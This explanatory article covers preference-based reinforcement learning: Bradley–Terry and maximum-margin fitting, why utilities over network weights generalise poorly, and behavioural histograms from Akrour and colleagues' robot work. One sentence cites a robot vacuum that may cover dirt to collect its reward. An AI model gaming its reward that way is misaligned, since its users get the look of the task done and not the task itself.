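# Policy parameters and behavioural features in learning from human preferences

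## Learning a policy from human comparisons

Preference-based reinforcement learning is a family of methods for training an agent from human judgements about which of two attempts at a task was better. In ordinary reinforcement learning, the agent learns by trial and error to collect as much reward as it can, as measured by a reward function, a formula that gives a number to each situation. In the preference-based version, nobody writes this formula. Instead, a person compares pairs of attempts, an algorithm fits a scoring function to the answers, and the agent learns to get a high score from that function. Roboticists were developing such methods by 2011, and companies now train chatbots with methods descended from them. Designers of all these methods must choose whether the scoring function takes as input the numbers that define the agent or numbers that describe what the agent does.

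### One small robot

In *Preference-Based Policy Learning* (2011), Akrour, Schoenauer and Sebag used a simulated robot with eight infrared sensors, each with a range of 6 cm, and two motors, one for turning and one for forward speed. At every time step, a neural network with ten hidden units converts the eight sensor readings into two motor commands.

That mapping from readings to commands is the robot's **policy**. The **policy parameters** are the network's weights, the numbers that set how strongly each unit acts on the next. The paper reports 121 of them, although counting the connections, with a bias for each layer, gives 112. Running the policy once produces a **trajectory**, the record of states and actions during that run. In one experiment the robot had to cross a maze in 2,000 steps, so each trajectory was a log of 2,000 rows of ten numbers.

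**Behavioural features** condense such a log into numbers that describe what the policy did. Akrour and colleagues grouped similar rows into fewer than 1,000 clusters, which they named sensorimotor states, and recorded the share of the run that the robot spent in each. A **utility** is a function, fitted to human comparisons, that scores a whole trajectory. A policy's utility is the average utility of the trajectories it produces, because sensor and motor noise makes every run a little different.

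### Why ask for comparisons

The motivating application was robot swarms. People know what they want a swarm to do as a group, but they usually don't know what each robot must do to achieve it, so they cannot write a reward function for an individual robot. They cannot demonstrate the task either, because no human can take the place of a robot with eight short-range sensors and two motors. An expert can still watch two attempts and pick the better one.

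Rewards are hard to write in many fields besides swarm robotics. Wirth, Akrour and colleagues (2017), in *A Survey of Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning Methods*, give the example of a robot vacuum cleaner that earns reward when its camera detects no dirt and may therefore cover the dirt up. Another of their examples is cancer treatment, where the patient's death ought to count as infinitely bad. Standard algorithms can't handle infinite rewards, so someone has to make up a finite penalty. When a task has several aims, the designer must also decide how much weight to give each one before seeing what behaviour results. Learning from comparisons doesn't require anyone to specify these penalties or weights.

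Comparisons are also quick to make. For *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017) paid contractors to compare short video clips of simulated robots and Atari games. Each comparison took three to five seconds on average. With about an hour of feedback, they trained a simulated robot to do a backflip, although they saw no clear way to write a reward for it by hand.

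Each answer carries very little information, because a comparison has two possible outcomes and so yields at most one bit. Twenty answers can therefore distinguish at most $2^{20}$ candidate utilities, about a million. This is far too few to identify a utility with one coefficient for each of the robot's 121 weights, which has $2^{121}$ variants even if each coefficient can take only two values.

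Structure can close much of this gap. Jamieson and Nowak (2011), in *Active Ranking using Pairwise Comparisons*, studied how many comparisons it takes to rank $n$ objects. Ranking 100 objects that could be in any order takes at least 525 comparisons, because there are 100! possible orders. If the objects are points in a plane and a person ranks them by distance from some ideal point, only about 12 million orders remain possible by their counting formula, and the lower bound drops to 24. In $d$ dimensions, their algorithm needs a number of comparisons proportional to $d \log n$ on average, provided it skips every question whose answer follows from earlier ones. If it picks questions at random, it needs almost all of the 4,950 pairs for 100 objects. The saving depends on knowing the objects' coordinates in advance, and a good set of behavioural features would supply such coordinates for policies.

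Each answer carries at most one bit, and may carry less. If the difference that matters is hard to see, the person more or less guesses, and the label carries almost no information. Xing (2026), in *Attention Limited Reward Learning*, models this by multiplying the true difference in reward $\delta$ by an attention factor $\beta$. The number of labels needed to tell which of two options is better then grows as $1/(\beta^2\delta^2)$, so halving $\beta$ quadruples the number of labels needed.

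### The Bradley–Terry model

Write $\tau^1 \succ \tau^2$ when the person prefers trajectory $\tau^1$ to trajectory $\tau^2$, and $U(\tau)$ for the utility of $\tau$. The Bradley–Terry model, which dates from 1952, turns a difference in utility into a probability:

$$P(\tau^1 \succ \tau^2) = \frac{e^{U(\tau^1)}}{e^{U(\tau^1)} + e^{U(\tau^2)}} = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-d}}, \qquad d = U(\tau^1) - U(\tau^2).$$

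Here $P$ is the probability that the person picks the first trajectory and $e$ is the base of natural logarithms. $P$ is 50% when the utilities are equal, 73% when the first trajectory's utility is higher by 1, and 98% when it is higher by 4. Elo ratings in chess similarly use the gap between two players' ratings to predict how often one beats the other.

Fitting the model means choosing $U$ so that the answers people gave come out as probable as possible, which is the same as making the logistic loss small:

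$$L(U) = -\sum_{(\tau^1,\tau^2,y)\in D} \Big[\, y \log P(\tau^1 \succ \tau^2) + (1-y)\log P(\tau^2 \succ \tau^1) \Big].$$

$D$ is the set of recorded comparisons. The label $y$ is 1 if the person chose the first trajectory, 0 if she chose the second, and ½ for a tie. Only differences in utility enter the formula, so adding the same constant to every utility has no effect on it. Christiano and colleagues computed $U$ by summing the outputs of a reward model, a neural network that scores each step of a clip. They also assumed that people answer at random 10% of the time, because the rate of human error doesn't fall to zero as the difference in utility between two clips grows.

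The model remains the default. *Beyond Pairwise Feedback* (2026) applies it to a simulated robot arm, with labels from a vision-language model instead of a person. But the model treats a weak preference as a small difference in utility, and Xing shows how that can go wrong. Suppose A is better than B and B is better than C, but people see B's advantage over C easily and A's advantage over C only faintly. The majority can be right about every pair and the fitted scores can still put B above A, and more data of the same kind does not help. Xing also found a circular pattern in votes from Chatbot Arena, where people choose between the answers of two language models. The pattern is larger than sampling noise, and no single score per language model can reproduce it.

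### The maximum-margin ranking problem

Akrour and colleagues fitted their utility differently, without assuming any probabilities. Let $\mu(\tau)$ be the vector of behavioural features of a trajectory and $w$ a vector with one weight per feature. The utility is $U(\tau) = \langle w, \mu(\tau)\rangle$, where the angle brackets mean "multiply matching entries and add up". The weights solve

$$\min_{w,\,\xi}\ \tfrac12\lVert w\rVert^2 + C\sum_{i=1}^{t}\xi_i \quad \text{subject to} \quad \langle w, \mu(\tau_i^{+})\rangle - \langle w, \mu(\tau_i^{-})\rangle \ge 1 - \xi_i, \quad \xi_i \ge 0.$$

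There are $t$ comparisons. In comparison $i$ the person preferred $\tau_i^{+}$ to $\tau_i^{-}$, and the constraint requires the preferred trajectory to score at least 1 higher. Scaling up the weights can raise any positive difference in score to 1, so the first term keeps $\lVert w\rVert^2$, the sum of the squared weights, small. Among all weights that meet the constraints, the smallest separate the preferred trajectories from the others by the widest margin. The slack variable $\xi_i$ is the amount by which the difference in comparison $i$ falls short of 1, and the constant $C$ sets the penalty for falling short. Without slack, two contradictory answers would make the problem unsolvable.

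Suppose the robot has only three sensorimotor states: open floor, a wall alongside, and a wall dead ahead. In one run it spends fractions 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1 of its time in these states, and in another 0.2, 0.3 and 0.5. The expert prefers the first run. With $C = 100$, the solution is $w = (1.25,\ 0,\ -1.25)$, with no slack. The weights treat open floor as good and a wall dead ahead as bad. The wall alongside gets a weight of zero because the robot spent the same fraction of time there in both runs, so the comparison provides no evidence about it.

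At the solution, each slack variable equals $\max(0,\, 1-d)$, where $d$ is the preferred trajectory's lead over the other. This is the hinge loss, which Wirth and colleagues list alongside the logistic loss in their survey.

| Lead $d$ of the preferred trajectory | Bradley–Terry probability of the recorded answer | Logistic loss | Hinge loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| −2 | 0.12 | 2.13 | 3 |
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.69 | 1 |
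| 1 | 0.73 | 0.31 | 0 |
| 4 | 0.98 | 0.02 | 0 |

Once the preferred trajectory scores at least 1 higher than the other, the hinge loss is zero and that comparison no longer changes the weights during training. The logistic loss never reaches zero, so every comparison continues to change them slightly.

### Linear rewards and summed features

A linear utility can look like a crude device, but it follows from an assumption that was already common in inverse reinforcement learning, which infers a reward function from an expert's demonstrations. There the designer describes each state $s$ by a feature vector $\phi(s)$, for instance the speed of a car and whether it has hit a pedestrian, and assumes a reward $r(s) = \langle w, \phi(s)\rangle$. Let $s_h$ be the state at step $h$ and let $\gamma$, a number between 0 and 1, discount later steps. Adding up the reward along a trajectory gives

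$$U(\tau) = \sum_{h} \gamma^h \langle w, \phi(s_h)\rangle = \Big\langle w, \sum_{h} \gamma^h \phi(s_h)\Big\rangle = \langle w, \mu(\tau)\rangle.$$

The weights are the same at every step, so they can be factored out of the sum. A reward linear in the features of a state therefore gives a utility linear in the features summed over the trajectory, with the same weight vector $w$. The small robot's time shares are a special case of these summed features, where $\phi_k(s)$ is 1 when the robot is in sensorimotor state $k$ and 0 otherwise, there is no discount, and the sum is divided by the number of steps.

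The sum discards the order of events. A robot that hits a wall and then finds the exit gets the same score as one that does these in the reverse order, if the time shares match. A person comparing the runs might care which event came first, but no choice of $w$ can represent that preference.

### The dilemma

*APRIL* (Akrour, Schoenauer and Sebag, 2012), a follow-up that chooses more carefully which behaviour to show the expert, describes an "expressiveness/tractability dilemma". Competent policies need a large, continuous search space, but the moderate number of rankings an expert can reasonably give is too few to learn a utility on that space. The behavioural space makes it possible to learn from so few rankings, but its description of behaviour may be too poor for a flexible policy.

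The researchers used networks with 37 weights to drive an underpowered car up a hill and 397 to set the doses in a simulated cancer treatment, and they expected policies to have thousands. They contrasted these numbers with the couple of dozen rankings used for learning.

The argument doesn't quite work if it rests on size alone. The 2011 robot had 121 weights and a behavioural description of up to 1,000 numbers, so the space in which learning succeeded may well have been the bigger one. Akrour and colleagues remark that the rankings are always few compared with the sensorimotor states. A long vector is less of an obstacle than it seems, because the maximum-margin solution is always a weighted sum of the differences between the compared trajectories. With twenty comparisons, the solution combines at most twenty directions, whatever the length of the vector. But the same would hold for a utility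 fitted to network weights. The advantage of behavioural features must therefore have another source, and Akrour and colleagues attribute it to the erratic way behaviour depends on the weights.

The maze illustrates the other half of the dilemma. With a range of 6 cm, the sensors give the same readings at every spot far from a wall, so open floor beside the exit and open floor beside the start fall into the same sensorimotor state.

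### Searching, learning and showing

Designers can work around this dilemma because they choose separately where to search for policies, where to learn preferences, and what to show the human. In the 2011 experiments, the search ran over network weights, the utility took time shares as its input, and the "expert" judged the run itself. This expert was a fixed rule that, in the maze, favoured the run that came closer to the exit or reached it sooner. *Preference-Based Policy Learning* deliberately excludes the distance to any target from its features, so the expert's judgements used information that the utility did not receive directly.

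Christiano and colleagues also searched over network weights, but they learned preferences with a second network that takes raw observations and actions as input, with no hand-made features. They also showed people clips of one or two seconds instead of whole trajectories. They collected about a hundred times as many comparisons as the 2012 work, using less than ten times as much human time. Abdelkareem, Shehata and Karray (2024), in *Advances in Preference-based Reinforcement Learning*, also describe the shorter clips as saving the expert effort.

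Recent work on robots often still uses the older linear form. In *Batch Active Learning of Reward Functions from Human Preferences* (2024), a trajectory's reward is a weighted sum of its features, and each answer updates a probability distribution over the weights. *Asking Smarter Questions* (2026) adds a coefficient for how much each feature influences the person's answer to a given question, because people who see a whole trajectory may attend to only part of it.

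Some methods learn preferences in the same space they search. Wirth and colleagues describe a 2012 method by Wilson and others that keeps a probability distribution over policy parameters and updates it after every comparison. Direct preference optimisation, now common for language models, also fits the policy's parameters to the comparisons, without a separate reward model.

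## Why human preferences are hard to learn from policy parameters

Akrour and colleagues tried the simplest approach, fitting the utility to the same policy parameters they searched over, but did not get an accurate utility for the maze robot's network weights. People judge what the robot does, which Akrour and colleagues say depends on its weights in a "highly non-smooth way". Networks with very different weights can also behave identically, which makes it even harder to generalise from one weight vector to another.

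### A robot at a wall

For example, a robot might have two front sensors, whose readings $l$ (left) and $r$ (right) rise as a wall gets closer. A network with two hidden units, which sit between its input and output, controls which way the robot turns. Each hidden unit outputs the weighted sum of its inputs, or zero if that sum is negative. The robot turns right if the weighted sum of the hidden units' outputs is positive and left if it is negative.

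In policy A, one hidden unit reads the left sensor and the other reads the right sensor, with output weights of 1.00 and −0.98. The weighted sum is $l - 0.98r$, so the robot turns away from the closer wall. Policy B has output weights of 0.98 and −1.00. Policy C is policy A with its hidden units in the opposite order.

| Policy | Unit 1 (left, right, output) | Unit 2 (left, right, output) | Distance from A | Total when $l = r = 1$ | Turn |
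|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1, 0, 1.00 | 0, 1, −0.98 | 0 | 0.02 | right |
| B | 1, 0, 0.98 | 0, 1, −1.00 | 0.03 | −0.02 | left |
| C | 0, 1, −0.98 | 1, 0, 1.00 | 3.44 | 0.02 | right |

In straight-line distance between their lists of six weights, B is about 120 times closer to A than C is. But C turns the same way as A in every situation, while B turns the other way when a wall is directly ahead. A and B turn differently only when the two readings are within about 2% of each other. In a maze, one such difference can determine whether the robot ends up at the exit or back at the start, because it meets different walls after the turn.

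Any learner that assumes similar weights have similar utilities will misjudge these policies. A common example is the Gaussian process, a probability distribution over functions in which closer points have more strongly correlated values. With the usual squared-exponential formula and a length scale of 1, the correlation is $e^{-\text{distance}^2/2}$, which is 0.9996 for A and B and 0.003 for A and C. If a person likes A, the model predicts that she will like B almost exactly as much, and it predicts almost nothing about C. A much shorter length scale would weaken the correlation between A and B, but each answer would then inform the model only about policies very close to those the person saw.

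### Millions of copies of one network

Policy C is one of many possible copies with the same behaviour. The 2011 robot's network had ten hidden units, which can be arranged in $10! = 3{,}628{,}800$ orders without changing its behaviour, as long as each unit keeps its own incoming and outgoing weights. If the units use the tanh function, which satisfies $\tanh(-x) = -\tanh(x)$, reversing the sign of all the weights into and out of any unit also leaves the behaviour unchanged. This multiplies the count by $2^{10}$, for a total of about 3.7 billion weight vectors per behaviour.

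A linear utility, like the one Akrour and colleagues fit, can't represent this equivalence. Reversing the signs of all of a tanh unit's weights leaves the policy unchanged but reverses that unit's contribution to the utility. A linear utility could therefore score equivalent networks equally only if it ignored every hidden unit.

Averaging parameters can also produce a bad policy. The midpoint between A and C is a network in which both hidden units take input from both sensors with weights of 0.5 and have output weights of 0.01. Its total is $0.01(l + r)$, so it always turns right, even into a wall on its right.

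These copies do little harm to the search, because the robot needs only one of them. But they make it harder to learn a utility that generalises across the whole space, because the learner has to learn people's preferences again for each copy. A learner that stays near a single weight vector may never encounter the other copies.

Even then, the number of weights is a problem. To improve a policy by small steps, a learner must estimate how the utility changes in each direction. Menn, Kober and colleagues (2026), in *Local Preferential Bayesian Optimization*, test a method that makes one comparison per parameter for each such estimate. The 2011 robot would need 121 comparisons before the first change to its policy, several times the roughly two dozen rankings Akrour and colleagues used for learning in 2012.

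### Ranking policies without a utility

A learner can avoid false generalisation by not generalising at all. *Preference-based reinforcement learning* (Busa-Fekete, Szörényi and colleagues, 2014) uses an evolution strategy, which draws seven candidate parameter vectors from a probability distribution, keeps the best three, moves the distribution towards them and repeats. The selection depends only on which candidates are better, not by how much, so comparisons can replace rewards. Each candidate is judged on its own runs, so policies like A and B cause no confusion.

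Runs of the same policy vary, so Busa-Fekete and colleagues define policy $X$ as better than policy $Y$ if a run of $X$ is more likely to beat a run of $Y$ than the reverse. This relation can be circular, with X beating Y, Y beating Z and Z beating X. They therefore rank each candidate by the number of rivals it beats, a rule from voting theory known as the Copeland ranking. To estimate how often $X$ wins, their algorithm runs both policies $n$ times and compares every run $x_i$ of one with every run $y_j$ of the other:

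$$\hat S(X,Y) = \frac{1}{n^2}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\sum_{j=1}^{n} \mathbf{1}[x_i \succ y_j].$$

The symbol $\mathbf{1}[\cdot]$ is 1 if the statement in brackets is true and 0 otherwise, and a pair of runs that cannot be ranked counts as ½. For a single pair of policies, the true value lies within $\sqrt{\ln(2/\delta)/(2n)}$ of the estimate with probability at least $1-\delta$. The algorithm is a "race" because it stops sampling a candidate once that candidate's comparisons with all the others are clear, or once the algorithm has decided whether the candidate and each of its remaining rivals are among the best three.

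If no two policies are exactly tied and the limit on runs is high enough, the race very probably selects every policy in the Smith set, the smallest group whose members all beat every policy outside it. If the set is too large to select in full, the race very probably selects only policies from it. This guarantee covers one round of selection, and Busa-Fekete and colleagues leave the convergence of the whole search to future work.

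They tested the method on the simulated cancer treatment, where a policy sets the monthly dose for six months. A programmed rule compared the runs. It ranked any run where the patient survived above any where the patient died, and it could not rank two deaths. Between two survivors, it ranked a run higher if it was at least as good on both peak toxicity and final tumour size. After 10,000 simulated treatments, no competing method was better on both toxicity and tumour size. But the policy had only two parameters, one for tumour size and one for toxicity, so this result is very weak evidence about networks with a hundred weights.

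Busa-Fekete and colleagues count treatments, but their method needs many more comparisons than treatments. Seven candidates make 21 pairs. With three runs per candidate, the initial limit, a single generation takes up to $21 \times 3^2 = 189$ comparisons. With 100 runs each, the highest limit they allow, it takes up to 210,000. A person can't make that many comparisons, though a programmed rule can. Abdelkareem and colleagues point out that the method also cannot reuse its preferences, so each generation needs new ones. Busa-Fekete and colleagues suggest training a model to make some of the comparisons in place of the judge, which would bring back a learned substitute for human preferences.

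### A probability distribution over policies

Wilson, Fern and Tadepalli (2012), in *A Bayesian Approach for Policy Learning from Trajectory Preference Queries*, do reuse every answer. They assume that the expert has some target policy in mind, with unknown parameters $\theta$, and prefers whichever of two short trajectories looks more like what that policy would have done from the same starting state. Let $m(\tau,\theta)$ be the expected mismatch between a trajectory $\tau$ and the trajectories that policy $\theta$ produces, where mismatch means the distance between states plus the distance between actions, added up over the steps. The probability of an answer is

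$$P(\tau^1 \succ \tau^2 \mid \theta) = \Phi\!\left(\frac{m(\tau^2,\theta) - m(\tau^1,\theta)}{\sigma}\right),$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution, an S-shaped curve much like the Bradley–Terry one, and $\sigma$ sets how noisy the answers are. The method starts from a bell-shaped distribution over $\theta$ centred on zero and multiplies it by the probability of each recorded answer. The result is the posterior, which gives most weight to the parameters that best explain the answers. A sampling algorithm draws parameter vectors from it, and the learner uses the most probable one it finds.

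The posterior is a distribution over parameters, but the expert's answers affect it only through behaviour. To score a parameter vector, the method runs it in a simulator and compares the resulting trajectories with those the expert saw. Two parameter vectors that behave alike explain the answers equally well, however far apart they are. This removes the false distances of the wall example, but the method needs a good simulator and a sensible measure of distance between states. Abdelkareem and colleagues consider this distance measure the method's main weakness, because it restricts the method to states described by a few continuous numbers.

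The policies in these experiments also choose actions at random, with probabilities that change gradually as the parameters change. If the robot at the wall turned right with probability $1/(1+e^{-\text{total}})$, policy A would turn right 50.5% of the time and policy B 49.5%. Their average behaviour would then be nearly the same, like their weights. However, neither policy would turn reliably in one direction. Larger weights would make the choice more decisive, but they would also bring back the abrupt change in behaviour.

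Wilson and colleagues used four simulated tasks: the acrobot (a two-link robot that swings up into a handstand), an underpowered car on a hill, a pole balanced on a cart, and a bicycle. The policies had 12, 16, 12 and 100 parameters. A program took the place of the human expert and answered queries by comparing trajectories with a hand-designed target policy. The learner's model assumes that experts answer this way, so the tests don't show what happens when a real person judges differently.

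The acrobot needed only 25 randomly chosen comparisons. In the hill task, 50 comparisons chosen for their expected effect on the posterior did as well as more than 500 random ones. Wilson and colleagues attribute the difference to "plateaus" in the policy space, regions where policies behave almost identically. Two randomly drawn policies often produced trajectories that were hard to tell apart.

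Some of this redundancy is exact. The policies compute a score for each action as a weighted sum of state features, then turn the scores into probabilities. Adding the same vector to every action's weights shifts all the scores by the same amount, which leaves the probabilities unchanged. The hill policy has eight features and two actions, so it has 16 parameters, but at most 8 independent directions in parameter space affect the probabilities. By the same argument, the bicycle policy has at most 80 such directions out of 100. The number of directions that the data must determine is the **effective dimension**.

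The bicycle task has by far the most parameters, but random questions worked about as well there as carefully chosen ones. Wilson and colleagues started the trajectories close to balance, where good policies are not rare and quickly diverge from bad ones. Uninformative questions did more harm in the 16-parameter hill task.

### When the parameters are few and smooth

Some systems have parameters that are much better suited to learning. *Active Preference Learning with Discrete Choice Data* (Brochu, de Freitas and Ghosh, 2007) presents a method that helps artists set the parameters that determine how shiny or metallic a material looks in computer graphics. Small adjustments can still have uneven effects, but no feedback loop turns a slight change into a completely different picture.

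Their method is an early form of preferential Bayesian optimisation. It shows the user two images, fits a Gaussian process over the parameters to all the choices made so far, and uses the fitted model to pick the next pair. One image is the current best according to the model. The other has the highest expected improvement, a measure that favours settings likely to look better and settings where the model's predictions are uncertain. The method is designed to be accurate only near the best settings, because modelling the whole space well would take many more questions.

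The method found the optimum within 50 comparisons on artificial test functions with two and four parameters, but not on those with six. Brochu and colleagues thought that asking a user more than 50 questions would be unacceptable. The functions have three peaks along each axis, so there are 9 peaks with two parameters, 81 with four and 729 with six.

In a user study, five people searched for a given target among 38 materials. They needed 8.56 clicks on average with this method, and about 18 with either of two alternatives, in which the program picked images to fill the space evenly or picked those its model was least certain about. Seeing one new image per click would take about 19 clicks on average, so the two alternatives barely helped.

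Brochu, Brochu and de Freitas (2010), in *A Bayesian Interactive Optimization Approach to Procedural Animation Design*, extended the method to smoke animations with up to 12 parameters. With four unknown parameters, users needed an average of 12.43 rounds to match a target animation when an expert set the length scales, but only 8.45 when the system learned them from earlier users' sessions. With all 12 parameters, users saw four animations per round and could also fix parameters or narrow their ranges by hand. They finished in an average of 5.38 rounds, but their final settings were an average distance of 1.23 from the target, where the maximum possible was 3.46. With four parameters and the same number of animations per round, the average distance was 0.22, where the maximum possible was 2.

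Walking with a robotic exoskeleton, a motorised frame worn on the legs, is physically more complicated than smoke, but the wearer's preferences can still be learned from a few gait parameters. *Preference-Based Learning for Exoskeleton Gait Optimization* (2019) describes CoSpar, a system that tuned the gait of the Atalante exoskeleton for comfort. CoSpar chose from a library of gaits computed in advance, and the gaits that users preferred formed compact regions of the parameter space. This means that a gait close to a comfortable one is usually comfortable too, a property that the wall-avoiding robot lacks.

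LineCoSpar, the successor to CoSpar, is designed to handle more parameters. In *Human Preference-Based Learning for High-dimensional Optimization of Exoskeleton Walking Gaits*, Tucker, Cheng and colleagues (2020) explain that earlier methods were limited to a few dimensions because they required too much computation. With ten possible values for each of six parameters, there are a million gaits to evaluate before every question. LineCoSpar considers only the handful of gaits along one line through the parameter space at a time. Tucker and colleagues tested it in simulation and with people. According to Menn and colleagues, this approach reaches six dimensions.

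### Up to a hundred parameters

Recent work on preferential Bayesian optimisation goes further, mostly with simulated judges. In *Adaptive KappaSharp*, Shao, Wang and colleagues (2026) test problems with 5 to 20 parameters, including a 16-parameter controller for medical plasma treatment. They note that the standard method compares a new pair of candidates each time, never reusing one from an earlier pair. Their correction to the fitted model improves results by up to 10.9%. Gaussian processes remain impractical for language models. *Efficient Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback via Bayesian Preference Inference* (2025) points out that the computation and memory they need scale poorly with both the number of parameters and the number of comparisons.

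Menn and colleagues reach 102 parameters by searching only part of the space. Their most robust method looks for new policies inside a box around the best policy so far. The box grows after several candidates in a row beat that policy and shrinks after several fail. This method produced the best final policies on both test tasks, a simulated one-legged hopper with 33 parameters and a two-legged walker with 102.

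These results depend on a decent starting point and many comparisons. Each search began from the best of 165 random policies for the hopper and 510 for the walker. Without a promising start, the purely local methods were less reliable. The searches then ran for 330 iterations on the hopper and 1,020 on the walker. At one comparison per iteration, the walker search used about twenty times the 50 questions that Brochu and colleagues considered the most a user would accept. The preferences came from noisy simulated rewards, and Menn and colleagues caution that real people may be less consistent or unable to tell two options apart. Both robots used linear policies, which have no hidden units to reorder.

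The limit has risen from about six parameters to about a hundred when the judge is a program, but much less with human judges. LineCoSpar handled six parameters, and users of the animation tool managed 12 with the help of manual controls.

### Dimension, non-smoothness and redundancy

Learning can succeed even with a large number of parameters. *We Still Don't Understand High-Dimensional Bayesian Optimization* (Doumont, Fan et al., 2025) reports that a simple linear model matches the best existing methods on tasks with 60 to 6,000 parameters. *Understanding High-Dimensional Bayesian Optimization* (Papenmeier, Poloczek and Nardi, 2025) traces many earlier failures to the usual starting values for a Gaussian process, which can make the gradients vanish so that the fit never improves. Both papers use numerical scores, which carry more information than comparisons, and Doumont and colleagues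 had more than 20,000 observations on some tasks. The main difficulty with high dimension is getting enough data, and people can't supply data on that scale.

Menn and colleagues varied dimension and smoothness separately, on artificial functions with 8 to 96 parameters. Local search was most useful when there were many parameters and the function changed quickly. On very smooth functions it helped less, and from a poor start it sometimes did worse than global search. In the six-parameter test of 2007, the function was smooth at a fine scale, and the difficulty came from dimension, which multiplied the number of peaks. In the hill task of Wilson and colleagues, the main problem was redundancy, since the two policies in most random pairs looked alike. The race of Busa-Fekete and colleagues had only two parameters and neither of these problems, but it needed many runs because runs are noisy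 and the method discards its answers.

Dimension is unlikely to explain why a utility fitted to the 2011 robot's weights failed, because the robot's behavioural description could also be long. Non-smoothness and redundancy were both present, and the failure doesn't show how much each contributed. Redundancy like that in the wall example is easier to fix than non-smoothness. Sorting the hidden units by their output weights would turn policy C back into policy A, but policy B would still be just as close to A and would still turn the wrong way.

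## Describing a policy by what it does

Describing a policy by a record of the robot's run addresses both redundancy and non-smoothness. Equivalent networks produce the same record, apart from noise, while networks whose behaviour diverges at a wall produce different ones. Akrour and colleagues therefore converted the log of each run into a list of time fractions and fitted the utility to that list.

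### From a log to a histogram

A clustering algorithm goes through the rows of the log in order and keeps a list of centres, beginning with the first row. It compares each later row with every centre, taking the largest difference between matching entries as the distance. A row farther than a threshold $\varepsilon$ from all existing centres becomes a new centre. Each centre $s_i$ defines one **sensorimotor state**, the group of rows within $\varepsilon$ of it. The share of the run spent in that state is

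$$\mu_i = \frac{\text{number of steps } h \text{ with } \lVert x_h - s_i\rVert_\infty < \varepsilon}{H},$$

where $x_h$ is the row at step $h$ and $H$ is the number of steps. The list of these shares is the run's behavioural histogram.

For example, a robot might have one sensor on its side, whose reading rises as a wall gets closer, and one motor that sets its speed. The sensor reading and motor setting both lie between 0 and 1. With $\varepsilon = 0.45$, the value Akrour and colleagues used, a ten-step log from this robot splits into two clusters.

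| Step in log 1 | Sensor | Speed | Distance to centre 1 | Distance to centre 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (becomes centre 1) | 0.0 | 1.0 | 0.0 | 0.7 |
| 2 | 0.0 | 1.0 | 0.0 | 0.7 |
| 3 | 0.0 | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.7 |
| 4 | 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.6 |
| 5 | 0.1 | 0.8 | 0.2 | 0.6 |
| 6 | 0.2 | 0.8 | 0.2 | 0.5 |
| 7 (becomes centre 2) | 0.7 | 0.3 | 0.7 | 0.0 |
| 8 | 0.8 | 0.2 | 0.8 | 0.1 |
| 9 | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.2 |
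| 10 | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.2 |

In log 1, the robot drives fast on open floor for six steps and slowly along a wall for four, so the histogram is (0.6, 0.4). In log 2, the robot reaches the wall sooner. The first two rows of the log are (0.1, 0.9) and (0.2, 0.8), and in the other eight the sensor reads 0.7 or more and the speed is 0.3 or less, so the histogram is (0.2, 0.8).

Suppose the expert wants a robot that follows walls and prefers log 2. The difference between the histograms, log 2 minus log 1, is $z = (-0.4,\ 0.4)$. The smallest weights that give log 2 a lead of 1 point in the direction of $z$:

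$$w = \frac{z}{\lVert z\rVert^2} = \frac{(-0.4,\ 0.4)}{0.32} = (-1.25,\ 1.25).$$

Log 2 now scores 0.75 and log 1 scores −0.25. This solution requires a penalty $C$ of at least 3.125 for falling short of the full lead. With $C = 1$, the value used in the 2011 experiments, the weights are (−0.4, 0.4) and the lead is only 0.32. The two sets of weights are proportional, so they rank all runs in the same order.

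### Why the description carries over to new policies

The designer of this algorithm chooses only $\varepsilon$ and the scale of the readings, and does not have to define a wall or an exit. The robot can compute its own score on board. This matters for robot swarms, for which Akrour and colleagues did not expect a good simulator soon. They tested the method in simulation, but it does not use facts that only a simulator could supply, such as the distance to an obstacle.

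The list of clusters grows as new policies take the robot into new situations, but old comparisons remain usable. Runs recorded before a cluster was discovered get a share of zero for it. Logs 1 and 2 would both have a zero for the new cluster, so the difference between them would not change, and the cluster's weight would be zero until a comparison involved it.

Giving earlier logs a share of zero for a new centre is a convention, and it can be wrong. Suppose a later run adds a third centre at (0.2, 0.5), for moderate speed on open floor. Steps 3 to 6 of log 1 lie within 0.45 of both this centre and centre 1. A recount would give log 1 the shares (0.6, 0.4, 0.4), which add up to more than 1, and log 2 the shares (0.2, 0.8, 0.2). The fitted weights would then be (−1.11, 1.11, −0.56) instead of (−1.25, 1.25, 0). But a recount needs the raw logs, and Akrour and colleagues designed the histogram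 for robots with little memory.

The utility doesn't take the network's weights as input, so it doesn't depend on how the designer parameterises the policy. Comparisons collected with one network can guide the search for a larger one, or for a controller that isn't a network at all, as long as the robot keeps the same sensors and motors.

RiverSwim, an artificial problem that Akrour and colleagues analysed, shows that many policies can produce the same behaviour. Its states lie in a row, and the agent starts at the left end and should reach the right end. A policy assigns "left" or "right" to each state. The agent never gets past the first state marked "left", so the directions assigned beyond it make no difference. With 20 states, there are more than a million policies but only 20 different sets of visited states. In a two-dimensional version, a 4×4 grid with runs of 16 steps, about 4.3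 billion policies reduce to 6,334 distinguishable descriptions.

In the same problem, the fitted weights can fail to reward progress beyond the runs the expert has compared. If the expert compares a run that reached state 3 with one that reached state 7, the solution gives a weight of ¼ to each of states 4 to 7 and zero to all the others. A run that reaches state 12 then scores no higher than one that reaches state 7, so the search needs some other incentive to explore.

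### What time shares leave out

The share of time a robot spends in each place contains some information about its speed, but not about the order of events. A robot that reaches the exit at step 1,000 of a 2,000-step run and stays there spends a larger share of the run at the exit than one that arrives at step 1,900. If the robot passes through the exit and wanders off, we can't tell from the shares when it arrived.

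Places that produce similar sensor readings share a cluster. The arena in the 2011 experiments covered 6.4 square metres, and a circle whose radius is the sensors' 6 cm range covers less than 0.2% of that. The motor commands can't help distinguish places, because the network computes them from the same readings. In a task with two robots, the sensors could barely distinguish the other robot from an obstacle.

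The starting position also affects the histogram. If the robot starts 300 steps away from the nearest wall, it spends 15% of a 2,000-step run on open floor, no matter how well it follows walls afterwards. Akrour and colleagues suggest discarding the first part of each run, which reduces this effect but also removes the policy's early behaviour.

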